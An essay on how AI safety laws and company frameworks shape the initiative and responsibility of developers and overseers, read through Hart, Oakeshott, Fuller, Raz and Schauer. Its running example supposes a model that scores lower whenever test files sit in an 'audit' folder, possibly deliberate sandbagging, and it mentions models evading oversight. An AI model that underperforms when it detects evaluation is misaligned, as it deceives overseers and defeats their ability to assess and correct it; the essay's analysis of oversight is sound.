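# How codified AI safety rules affect the initiative and responsibility of developers and overseers

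## What are codified AI safety rules, and what might they do to the people who follow them?

Codified AI safety rules are written requirements for how the makers of advanced AI systems should look for severe dangers, reduce them and report them. A legislature, a public regulator or the company's own management may impose them. The earliest rules for frontier models, the most capable models of their day, were voluntary company policies dating only from September 2023. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force that build on those policies, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

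All these rules are meant to make companies more careful, but they also affect each person who works under them. A written rule may help someone notice a danger they would have missed, or it may lead them to think that anything outside the rule is not their concern. It is not obvious from the text of the rules which effect will prevail, or in what circumstances.

### Company frameworks, statutes and the European code

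A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger further duties. For example, the company commits to stronger protection against theft and misuse if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Eight of the frameworks also set conditions under which the company would halt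 development until its safeguards were adequate.

California was the first American state to give such documents legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds they use and the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. All frontier developers, large or not, must report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a model when this causes death or injury.

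New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian law closely, often word for word. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it approaches the topic. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

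The EU AI Act imposes binding obligations on the providers of the largest general-purpose models, and providers can choose to sign a Code of Practice that sets out steps for showing compliance. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the Code's safety chapter, while Meta declined to sign and has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The table below is based on the texts of the state laws and, for Europe, on Kodama and Chen's guide.

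| Rule | Who is bound | Deadline for incident reports | Outside checks | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No compulsory audit; the framework must cover the use of third parties | In force since January 1, 2026 |
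| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | As in California | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Companies with a model deployed in the EU and trained with at least 10^25 operations, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators for new models, with an exception for models "similarly safe or safer" than earlier ones | Signatories since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

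Under all three state laws and the Code, the company writes the framework it must follow. The legislators chose the topics and left the content to the developer. For example, SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk but sets no threshold that a model must stay below. The Code is somewhat more demanding. Signatories define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached.

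Once a company publishes its framework, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million each time the company violates it, and New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company can still lawfully withdraw a commitment it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

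*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them devise their own practices and gives public bodies the means to check the results. The California legislature recognized that paperwork would not be enough, writing in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The statute therefore relies on developers to take a good deal of care that it does not require.

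Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, reads the same design more critically, arguing that European officials are enforcing rules whose key terms the companies define, and that important judgements pass as technical details. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model can do, it counted the model's refusal of a dangerous task as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task if it had been willing. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but objects that nothing obliged OpenAI to present it as a choice, which makes it hard for an outsider to ask who made it and why.

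### The people under the rules

These laws penalize companies, but people in very different positions do the work of complying. Executives decide what the framework promises and whether to amend it. In California, a large developer must give its officers and directors, at least once a quarter, whatever employees have disclosed through an anonymous internal channel. Product managers decide what ships and when, and for them a safety rule is mostly one more step before launch. Engineers build and test the models. They may never have read the framework, but they encounter its requirements as test suites and forms.

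"Overseer" here means anyone whose job is to monitor AI systems or the companies that develop them, and who has some power to intervene. Internal safety staff carry out the assessments promised in the framework. SB 53 gives them their own legal category, "covered employee", and the Code calls for them to be independent and adequately resourced. Operators supervise AI systems already in use, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. Regulators monitor the companies from outside.

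Regulators also work under written rules. California's Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers and "may" review those from members of the public, and New York's act draws the same distinction for its own office. An official who follows up a warning from the public is therefore using discretion, and will need time to do it. Capacity is still limited. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17, about six weeks before the law was to take effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

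### Initiative and four senses of responsibility

Initiative here means noticing and acting on a danger that no rule required anyone to look for. A tester shows diligence by carefully running all forty required tests, and initiative by devising another because the results looked wrong. The action can be small, such as repeating a test or writing to a colleague.

Responsibility is harder to define because people use the word for at least four things, and a person can have some of them without the others. A duty is a task that belongs to a person in advance. Answerability means that others can ask a person to explain and justify a decision. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a claim for damages. Felt responsibility is a person's sense that they should prevent an outcome or answer for it.

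The statutes use "responsible" in more than one of these senses. SB 53 describes covered employees as people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk", where the word means duty. The RAISE Act requires each large developer to name a contact who is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from the state, which is close to answerability, although strictly the contact only has to receive the questions. The same act preserves a company's right to argue that some other person, entity or factor "may be responsible" for a harm, where the word concerns liability. A legislature can assign duty, answerability and liability by writing them into law, but it cannot directly make people feel responsible.

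Suppose an engineer is running routine coding tests on a model a week before its release. The model does well, but its scores drop whenever the test files sit in a folder with "audit" in its name. There may be an ordinary explanation, or the model may be deliberately scoring lower when it detects that it is being examined. No procedure covers this case. The company does require a named safety lead to sign off each release against the thresholds in the framework, but the model has crossed none of them.

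The sign-off rule raises answerability, because everyone would know whom to ask after an accident, and it gives the safety lead a definite duty. But it could well make the engineer feel less responsible for the odd result and leave it in a log file, because somebody senior is in charge of safety and the official tests found no problem. Without the rule, the engineer might have worried more, but nobody in particular would have had to answer for the release. A rule requiring the safety lead to reply in writing to any unexplained result might have prompted the same engineer to speak up.

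The new laws would do little to settle this case. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has. A strange test score falls well short of that. The deadline alone does not require the company to investigate the score, although its framework must describe how it identifies incidents. If the engineer took the worry to the authorities, their legal protection would depend on their job title and state. In California, SB 53's special protection for reports of danger covers only certain employees. Other staff there are protected when they report a breach of the law, as Kodama and Chen point out, but an unexplained score is not obviously a breach. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI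 Safety Law* (2026).

### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that codified rules make people passive. Once a rule defines how much care is enough, people stop judging that for themselves. They focus on the listed dangers, since those are what managers and auditors check. If an unlisted danger then causes harm, they can truthfully say they did everything the rule required.

The content of current frameworks makes this somewhat plausible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, so their staff could follow the framework fully without anyone looking beyond the familiar categories. But the scores cover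 only written commitments, and staff may still look for unknown risks on their own initiative.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises might make matters worse by giving them a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues found vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in companies' frameworks, even for decisions as serious as pausing development. But the companies wrote those frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so its fines can hardly explain the wording.

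The opposing hypothesis is that people act on a danger mainly when a rule backs them. An engineer who delays a launch on a hunch uses up colleagues' goodwill and will often be wrong. A rule can make the delay part of the job and provide time and protection. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before a release, and signatories must let staff challenge risk decisions openly and must not retaliate against those who report systemic risks to the authorities. On this view, the engineer with the odd test score was worried all along but lacked the standing to act. A rule could also help with dangers it doesn't list, since a team hired to test for the listed ones will already have access to the model when an unlisted one appears.

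Both hypotheses could be true of the same rule, if it gave the safety lead more confidence and the engineer less reason to speak up. Under either hypothesis people mostly do what a rule requires, so the evidence that can distinguish them is how people behave in situations the rule doesn't cover. This evidence would favour passivity if the same staff raised fewer concerns about unlisted hazards after a rule was introduced, or if accident investigators kept finding people who had seen the warning and thought it was outside their remit. It would favour backing if such concerns became more common, if people cited the rule when they stopped something it did not mention, or if staff in workplaces without rules described dangers they had recognised but not dared to pursue.

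Such evidence needs a comparison with the same people before the rule or with similar people who lack one. Low initiative in a heavily regulated company proves little if it was just as low before the rules. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because cautious companies may write more rules and companies often write them after a scare. Even a rise in reported concerns is ambiguous, since it might come from bolder staff or more dangerous models.

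The new laws have produced very little of this evidence so far. California is due to start publishing anonymised yearly summaries of incidents and of covered employees' reports in 2027. New York's first report on incidents is due in 2028, and Illinois's by 2029. California's summaries of employee reports will include only those from people whose job is to manage risk, so they will omit concerns raised by engineers outside the safety team.

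## How does a written rule differ from a habit, and can legal institutions make people passive?

The worry that rules make people passive is much older than AI. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted that a community without officials needs its members to treat the rules as their own. Handing the rules over to officials brings great benefits, but the community can then get by even if its members don't treat the rules that way. Hart's terms, though developed for legal systems, help distinguish several easily confused changes that happen when a company turns an informal practice into a written procedure.

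### Habits, rules and the internal point of view

In *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of the book, Hart examines an older theory that law consists of orders that a sovereign backs with threats and most people habitually obey. He thinks the theory fails because people's habits do not make a rule. Suppose a group has a habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights and a rule that men take off their hats in church. In both cases an observer would see most people doing the same thing most of the time, but Hart finds three differences between habits and rules.

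A group has a habit of going to the cinema if its members' behaviour happens to coincide, and nobody need object when someone stays at home. Taking one's hat off in church is a rule, so a man who keeps his on has committed a fault, and others will press him to correct it. They will also regard his lapse as a good reason to criticise him, and normally he will agree. Hart cares most about the last difference, which is how people regard the behaviour. Cinema-goers need not have any opinion about the general practice, or even know that there is one, whereas a rule exists only if at least some of the group regard the behaviour as a standard for everybody. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way, but they also have views about how anyone ought to move it, and they correct each other and accept correction.

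In the next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart calls this outlook the internal point of view. A person who has it uses the rule to judge their own conduct and other people's, while a person with the external point of view uses it only to predict what will happen. Someone who watched a busy crossing long enough could predict that traffic will stop at a red light without understanding that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop. Some people take much the same view of rules that apply to them, and care about them only when they expect a penalty. Hart thinks their language reflects this, since they will say "I was obliged to" but have no use for "I had an obligation to". A man who gave his wallet to a gunman was obliged to hand it over but had no obligation to.

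Two engineers might both run every required test before a release, one because she thinks it would be wrong for anyone on the team to skip them, and the other because the release form will not go through otherwise. Their test logs would be identical. The difference would appear only if a colleague skipped a test, or if it became easy to skip one without anyone finding out.

The internal point of view is close to felt responsibility but differs from it, because Hart insists that a person can accept a rule without feeling compelled. Acceptance is a "critical reflective attitude", which people show by criticising themselves and others for breaking the rule and by treating such criticism as justified. This makes acceptance easier to observe than a feeling. However, accepting a rule does not require initiative, since a tester could hold every colleague strictly to the forty required tests and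 never think of a forty-first. The legal philosophers Joseph Raz and Frederick Schauer later took up the separate question of whether accepting a rule also means setting aside one's own judgement.

### What officials and written texts add

Nothing described so far requires rules to be written down. Hart imagines a community with no legislature, courts or officials, which lives entirely by unwritten "primary rules", his term for rules that tell people what to do and what not to do. He thinks this can work only in a small, close-knit community with shared beliefs and stable surroundings. Anywhere else, it will run into three problems.

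First, the rules are uncertain, because no text or official can settle disagreements about what they are or how far one of them reaches. The rules are also static. No one has the power to change them deliberately, so they change only as an optional practice slowly becomes usual and then compulsory, or as people gradually stop minding a breach. Finally, enforcement is inefficient. Arguments over whether someone has broken a rule can go on indefinitely, and the injured party or the group at large has to punish the offender, which can lead to feuds.

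Law deals with these problems through secondary rules, which are rules about the primary rules. A rule of recognition identifies which rules count, for instance those on a list everyone accepts as authoritative. Rules of change give somebody the power to introduce and repeal rules. Rules of adjudication give somebody the power to decide whether a person has broken a rule. California's SB 53 has rough equivalents of all three: the published framework, the company's power to amend it, and the attorney general's power to seek penalties.

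Hart says that putting unwritten rules on paper is very important but "not itself the crucial step". The crucial step is for people to accept the text as the proper way to resolve doubts. If a laboratory described its testing habits on an internal web page, but its engineers went on settling disagreements by asking whoever had been there longest, it would still have an unwritten practice in Hart's sense, and the page would only describe it. A codified rule therefore differs from a habit in that people treat the behaviour as a standard and use a text to settle what that standard is.

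Outsiders can learn and criticise an authoritative text more easily than unwritten standards, which exist in what the members of a group expect of one another. Hart does not dwell on this advantage. Stelling and colleagues could score twelve companies' safety frameworks because the companies had published them, and nobody could have done the same with the unwritten habits of twelve engineering teams. A written rule also helps newcomers, since a junior engineer can point to it when a senior colleague wants to skip a test. However, critics may end up assessing the document and may learn little from it about how the company works.

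### The price Hart names

In a community without officials, rules exist only if people widely share the internal point of view, meaning that they accept the rules as standards. Where there are officials, such wide acceptance is unnecessary. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the sixth chapter of his book, Hart argues that a legal system needs only general obedience to its primary rules and officials who accept the secondary rules as common standards for their work and criticise one another's lapses. Everyone else may obey out of fear or inertia, without any view about whether the rules are right. In the extreme case, only the officials have the internal point of view. Hart writes that such a society "might be deplorably sheeplike; the sheep might end in the slaughter-house", but he sees little reason to deny that it would have a legal system.

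Hart describes this as a possibility and does not claim that law tends to cause it. He says that people in a healthy society often accept the rules as common standards. In the ninth chapter, *Laws and Morals*, he writes that the balance between acceptance and mere obedience depends on many factors, and he suggests that a system may keep most people's allegiance if it is fair and looks after the vital interests of those it makes demands on. He worries there about oppression, because officials who don't need a group's support may use their power against it, but he still considers the gains from law "immense".

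The argument therefore needs two additions to support the claim that safety rules make people passive. The first is a link between obedience and carelessness, and a plausible one is that people who have stopped holding each other to a standard will also stop noticing when the officials have set it badly or left something out. The second is a reason to think that people lose interest in what the rules require, as well as in where the rules come from. Most citizens cannot explain what makes a statute valid, but they still think theft is wrong and would say so to a thief. Similarly, an engineer who has never opened the company's safety framework may be very strict about honest test results.

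The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron took the title of his article *All We Like Sheep* (1999) from this passage. He quotes it at the head of the article, then turns to Hart's contention that laws need not satisfy any demand of morality. Waldron notes that it is tempting to treat this contention as true by definition. The sheep passage is partly about definitions too, since Hart's point is that the society he describes would still count as having law. But it also describes something that can go wrong with a population once specialists run its rules.

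Leslie Green, another legal philosopher, extends that danger to law in general, arguing that law is by its nature "morally risky". In *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals*, Green (2008) calls Waldron's discussion of the passage important, though he draws somewhat different lessons from it. A customary community has no officials, so it cannot have a gap between official acceptance and popular obedience, but any community with law could develop one. Green expects new vices to become possible along with that gap. Oppression can be more efficient, rules can become less transparent, a new hierarchy can form, and people who ought to resist an injustice may put up with it because they benefit from legal order in other ways.

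Green also supplies part of the mechanism missing from Hart's account. A custom needs considerable support from the people who live by it. Once officials decide which rules are valid and specialised agencies enforce them, the rules can survive with less of that support, and they risk becoming "remote, technical, and arcane". Green calls the resulting vice legalism, by which he means both valuing legality above other things a political system should provide and letting law become alien to ordinary life. He compares it with Aristotle's view that each form of government has its own way of going bad, as when kingship turns into tyranny. A legalistic company might apply its safety framework with perfect consistency and complete every form, even though the framework's thresholds were wrong and the engineers who could have pointed this out did not know what the thresholds were.

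Green contrasts Hart with Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor and Hart's best-known opponent, on this point. Fuller typically blamed the failings of legal systems on too little legality, such as secret or contradictory rules. Green sides with Hart, who thought that officials could also do harm by applying bad rules impartially and correctly. If Green is right, better drafting and stricter enforcement will not remove the danger and may sometimes increase it.

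Green claims only that the risk is unavoidable. He says that how far acceptance shrinks depends on circumstances, and that officials alone accept the rules only in "really pathological cases". In *The Concept of Law Revisited* (1996), an earlier review of Hart's book, he recommended "caution rather than celebration" towards law. These arguments are conceptual and do not show how often acceptance shrinks or by how much.

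People can also follow customs without thinking about them. Hart himself points out that people may accept a system out of "an unreflecting inherited or traditional attitude", or because they want to do as others do. Everyone in a village governed by custom might enforce the rule about hats on everyone else without ever asking what it is for. Wilkinson (2010), in *Is law morally risky?*, argues that Hart's idea of acceptance is so weak that it gives no reason to suppose that people who accept a rule are any less alienated from it, and also criticises the idea itself as defective. If so, one would have to know both whether a company's staff accept its safety rules and why.

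The image of the sheep also leaves out what people gain from specialisation. Nobody has time to master every rule they live under, and a person who leaves their tax return to an accountant is not being sheeplike. If a rule sets out which biology tests are adequate, an engineer has more attention left for an odd result in the coding tests. They may instead put that attention into shipping the product sooner. Which they do probably depends more on what their managers reward than on the rule.

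### Oakeshott's case for habit

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott had a different objection, which applies even to people who accept their rules wholeheartedly. He is usually called a conservative, though that label can mislead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016). But he did think well of custom, and he explains why in his essay "The Tower of Babel" (1948).

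The essay contrasts two forms of moral life. In one, morality is a habit of feeling and conduct. People pick it up as children pick up their native language, by living among others who have it, and they act without looking for a rule. In the other, people consciously apply principles. Before they can act, they have to put an ideal or rule into words, defend it against objections and work out what it requires in the particular case. Oakeshott thinks this tends to inhibit action, because each stage gives people a chance to doubt. They can become confident in discussing their principles but unsure what to do. Constant analysis of conduct also gradually weakens the habits that used to guide it.

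If the team habitually investigates odd results, the engineer with the odd scores from the "audit" folder opens the files straight away, much as a fluent speaker corrects a slip. If the team treats safety as applying the framework, the engineer first has to ask which category of risk this belongs to, whether it is reportable and whose decision it is. These are reasonable questions, but the engineer may well have gone back to other work by the end of them.

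Oakeshott also thought that rules can hold only part of what a competent person knows. According to Falck's *Romanticism in Politics*, a critical review of Oakeshott's work, he saw two kinds of knowledge in every human activity: technical knowledge, which people can formulate as rules, and practical knowledge, which they can acquire only by taking part. A test suite records technical knowledge about a model, whereas an experienced tester's sense that a passing score looks wrong is practical. On Oakeshott's view, even a very well-drafted procedure would leave that sense out, and an organisation that relied on the procedure alone could not pass it on.

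Oakeshott also criticizes the pursuit of moral ideals, remarking that "every moral ideal is potentially an obsession" (quoted in Laursen, 2013, *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the paradoxes*). He gives the example of people so eager for justice that they forget charity. Something similar could happen to a safety team with a written list of catastrophic risks. Its members might work very hard on the listed risks but overlook signs of any others, and so show no initiative despite their effort.

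Hart and Oakeshott describe different kinds of change. Hart calls customary rules static because a community without rules of change cannot decide to alter its standards. Oakeshott writes that custom is "always adaptable and susceptible to the nuance of the situation" because people adjust it slightly each time they act on it, as speakers gradually alter a language without a vote. Both kinds of change matter in AI development. A team that tests by habit can try something new the morning after a surprise, without amending a document. But if more capable models made an old habit dangerous, such as leaving an agent to run unattended overnight, gradual adjustment could be far too slow, and someone would need the authority to end the practice that day.

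Oakeshott regarded both forms of morality as extremes, and said of the conscious pursuit of ideals that it was "not, by itself, a possible form of morality at all". He objected to the mixture he thought dominated modern Western morality, in which people expect principles to generate conduct and leave habit to correct those principles. He preferred that people act mainly from habit and use reflection to criticise their habits. He also granted that a reflective morality has advantages, because people who can state their principles can criticise and reform what they do, and can explain it to others who did not grow up with it.

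Oakeshott's argument is weakest where the existing habits are bad. If a company's engineers are used to shipping on schedule whatever the tests show, safety requires an interruption that forces everyone to stop and think. People also absorb the customs he prefers over a long time from a settled community, and a young company with many recent recruits may not have had time to form any. Finally, a rule can become a habit when people follow it for long enough, as fairness testing has for some AI developers.

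### Duty and aspiration

Fuller, despite his confidence in law, also described how obligation can stifle people. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he distinguished a morality of duty from a morality of aspiration. The morality of duty sets out the minimum that people need from each other for their society to function. Those who fall below it deserve blame or punishment, and those who meet it earn no particular praise. The morality of aspiration starts from the best that people can achieve. Someone who falls short of it has disappointed us but has not done wrong. Fuller borrowed a comparison from Adam Smith, who likened strict duties to the rules of grammar and the other virtues to a critic's advice on elegant writing. Following rules can make a writer's grammar exactly right but can't guarantee elegance.

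Fuller pictured a scale from the most basic obligations to the highest achievements, with a pointer marking where duty stops and aspiration begins. He thought that setting the pointer too high suppresses experiment and spontaneity, and that setting it too low leads people to qualify even their basic obligations according to their own standards.

Diligence fits this scale fairly well as a duty, and initiative as something closer to an aspiration. A legislature can punish a company for omitting a required test much more easily than for lacking curiosity, because nobody can say precisely how much curiosity would have been enough. That may be one reason why SB 53 relies on developers for care that it does not require.

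In Fuller's account, a minimum standard does not have to discourage people from doing more. A writer who has mastered grammar can concentrate on style, and an engineer who doesn't have to argue for basic tests before every release can use the time to develop better ones. Problems start when people mistake the minimum for the highest standard. A company that audits and rewards only the required tests encourages this mistake, although its staff might also make it without any rule, by copying what their colleagues usually do.

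### When an informal safety practice becomes a compliance function

The following example applies the theories of Hart, Oakeshott and Fuller to an imaginary company. It is not evidence that any real company has changed in this way.

Suppose a laboratory of thirty people has an unwritten practice. Anyone who sees a strange result from a model posts it to the whole group, and colleagues complain if someone keeps one quiet. This is already a rule in Hart's sense, because people treat the behaviour as a standard and regard criticism of anyone who departs from it as justified. The laboratory then grows to two thousand people and becomes subject to a state law. It sets up a compliance team to write down which kinds of results engineers must report, which form they must use, and who decides how to respond.

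The new procedure fixes the defects that Hart describes. A recruit can find out on the first day what to report, the team can add a new kind of result to the list within hours, and arguments about borderline cases end in a decision. Outsiders can also read the procedure and object to it. The drawback is that the practice no longer depends on the engineers' support. In the old laboratory, reporting would have died out if most people had stopped caring about strange results. Now the compliance team can keep the reports coming from staff who see them only as a condition of release.

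If the possibility Hart describes came about, engineers would file as many required reports as before, or more, so an auditor who counted reports would see no decline. But engineers would become less inclined to criticise one another for ignoring results that are not on the list. The change would show first in how people talked, with "we should look into that" giving way to "compliance will want a form for that". By Green's argument, if the compliance team drew up a poor list, fewer people outside the team would know enough to object. On Oakeshott's view, even the engineers who still cared would hesitate more, because they would have to classify a result before pursuing it. Fuller's distinction suggests that many would come to see the list as all that anyone could reasonably expect of them.

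The same theories allow for the opposite outcome. Hart thought that people tend to accept a system that treats them fairly, so a compliance team that explained its decisions and took up engineers' objections might keep the support of most of them. Those engineers would keep their earlier standards and could also cite a written rule to a manager who wanted to rush. And if the old laboratory's real custom had been to keep quiet about strange results, the engineers would have shown little initiative even before the rules were written.

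The procedure also can't be blamed for everything that had changed since the laboratory was small. On Hart's account, two thousand people in a fast-moving industry could not have lived by unofficial rules for long, even without a written procedure. The laboratory should therefore be compared with a company of the same size that has no compliance team, where people might have stopped reporting strange results altogether.

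## Does following a rule mean giving up one's own judgement?

People who take Hart's internal point of view treat a rule as a standard for everyone, but this does not settle how far they may still act on their own assessment of a case. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential answer. He thought that someone who follows a binding rule sets aside part of their own judgement, and that doing so can be rational.

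### Raz on exclusionary reasons

People usually decide by weighing reasons. An engineer deciding whether to run a slow safety test will consider the cost, the deadline and what the test might reveal. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz argued that a binding rule does more than add another reason to weigh. If the company requires the test, the engineer has a new reason to run it, and also a reason not to act on some of the competing reasons, such as the deadline. Raz called this second reason an exclusionary reason, which Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines as "a reason not to act for certain reasons". A colleague's request doesn't exclude other reasons in this way, so the engineer should consider it but may turn it down if the deadline matters more.

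Raz thought people could still consider the reasons a rule excludes, provided they don't act on them. According to Moore, he considered the opposite reading obviously wrong, since a person can go through the excluded arguments for amusement or practice. An engineer can therefore run the required test while believing it is useless, and can tell whoever maintains the test suite why. *The Service Conception* cites a further clarification by Raz that people remain free to rely on reasons in favour of what the rule requires, so an engineer who runs the test partly out of worry about the model is still following the rule.

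The exclusion is also limited in scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a manager who tells an employee to do a job in a certain way. The employee should not refuse on the grounds that another way would be more efficient, but the manager's authority may not extend to work that is dangerous or immoral. Even a real obligation can give way to something more important. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) describes someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch when an elderly relative urgently needs help. The person may well be right to break the promise, even though it was binding.

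Raz's test for when anyone should defer in this way is the "normal justification thesis". People already have reasons to act in certain ways, such as reasons not to release a dangerous model. An authority is normally legitimate if they are likely to comply better with those reasons by treating its directives as binding than by deciding for themselves what to do. The authority should also base its directives on those reasons. Moore describes Raz's example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator has to consider the arguments on both sides, and the decision binds both people even if the arbitrator weighed the arguments slightly wrongly.

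By this test, the same rule can have authority over one person and not another. A software engineer may well have good reason to defer to a threshold for dangerous biological knowledge that specialists drafted, but a virologist who knows more than the drafters did perhaps does not. If the drafters chose the threshold so that the next model would pass, they did not base it on the reasons that matter, and nobody has much cause to defer to it. This is a concern when companies write their own safety frameworks.

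The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that every rational person has a duty to act on their own moral assessment each time, and that anyone who obeys an order regardless of its merits violates that duty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Raz took the problem seriously in *The Problem of Authority*, a later defence of his own theory, and described it as how one could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". On his account, a person who defers because they would probably do worse alone is responding to their reasons in the best way open to them, whereas Wolff's duty would require them to rely on their own assessment and probably do worse.

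### Schauer on rules that fit some cases badly

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) summarises the theory in Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*. Schauer argues that every rule is a generalisation with a purpose behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, is over-inclusive because it also stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds from driving, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. DeCew notes in a review of the book that Schauer does not regard such mismatches as defects. A company's rule against releasing any model that scores above a certain mark on a biology test will have both kinds of mismatch. It may hold back a harmless model that has memorised textbook answers and let through a dangerous one that scores below its real ability.

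Schauer counts a generalisation as a rule only if it is "entrenched", meaning that people follow it even when departing from it would serve its purpose better. If they depart from it in those cases, they are using it as a rule of thumb. The same document could therefore be a rule for one team and a rule of thumb for another.

Schauer argues that following a rule can make sense even where it gives the wrong answer, because people who are free to make exceptions will make some wrong ones and tend to overestimate their own judgement. He asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that will probably lead to six mistakes in a thousand decisions over one that will probably lead to ten. He also thinks that some decisions belong to somebody else, however good one's own answer might be. A product manager who is sure that a safety threshold is too strict may be right and still not be entitled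 to change it. Schauer thinks that whether rules are better than discretion depends on who is deciding and in what setting.

Whether acting on one's own judgement breaks a safety rule depends largely on whether the rule covers too much or too little. An engineer who releases a model above the threshold because the rule seems over-inclusive breaks the rule. But if a rule says that a model must pass forty tests before release, an engineer can still ask for a delay after it passes them all, because the rule does not require anyone to release it. Initiative mostly consists of noticing what an under-inclusive rule has missed, so people can usually show it without disobeying anyone. The exception is what Schauer calls a closure rule, which requires officials to act where their instructions plainly apply and forbids them to act in any other case. Some managers may behave as if every model that passes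 must be released, though few companies would write that down.

Schauer also describes a middle position, which he thinks is close to how American judges work. They presume that a legal rule settles the case, and set it aside only for a very strong reason. One difficulty is that judges can't know whether such a reason exists without examining everything the rule was supposed to save them from examining. Schauer's tentative answer is that they can take a "peek", a quick look for anything that stands out. The engineer with the low scores from the "audit" folder is in much the same position. Nobody expects the engineer to work out from first principles whether the test suite is sound, but a quick look is enough to see that this result is odd.

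### Is a rule only strong evidence?

The main objection to Raz is that he makes rules more mysterious than they are. On a simpler view, a good rule is strong evidence about what to do, and people should give it a lot of weight without excluding other reasons. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd holds a similar view about political authorities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Moore uses a weather forecast to illustrate how expert advice works. A forecast of rain changes what one should believe about the weather, but the reasons for and against a picnic are still the fresh air and the risk of getting wet. Similarly, an engineer might treat a required test as evidence that the people who chose it knew of a danger, and might give it less weight after learning that they had overlooked something.

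This view should appeal to anyone worried about passivity, because people who treat a rule as evidence have to keep looking at the rest of the evidence.

Raz answered that weighing a directive against the reasons behind it counts those reasons twice. If the specialists who required a two-week test had already allowed for the drawbacks of a delay, an engineer who weighs those drawbacks against the requirement is counting them again. He also argued that people lose the benefit of an authority if they overrule it whenever they disagree. To use invented figures, if the specialists judge 95 cases in 100 correctly and the engineer judges 80 correctly, an engineer who follows the specialists only when he agrees with them will still get 80 right.

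The second answer works only against people who weigh evidence badly. A sensible engineer who knew those figures would give the specialists' view enough weight to follow it nearly always, and would do about as well as one who deferred. The evidence view has more trouble with rules that settle a question with no single right answer. For instance, California and New York set different deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident. It would be odd to treat these as conflicting evidence about the true deadline, because each legislature picked a reasonable number and so created a new duty for companies.

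The two views are closer than they seem on when to stop deferring. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz took no position on whether a clearly mistaken directive is binding, but pointed out that people can spot a clear mistake without redoing the reasoning. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the sum is wrong. An error of several thousand might go unnoticed until someone redoes the sum. An engineer can therefore defer to a test suite and still recognise some of its failures, although the obvious ones may not be the worst.

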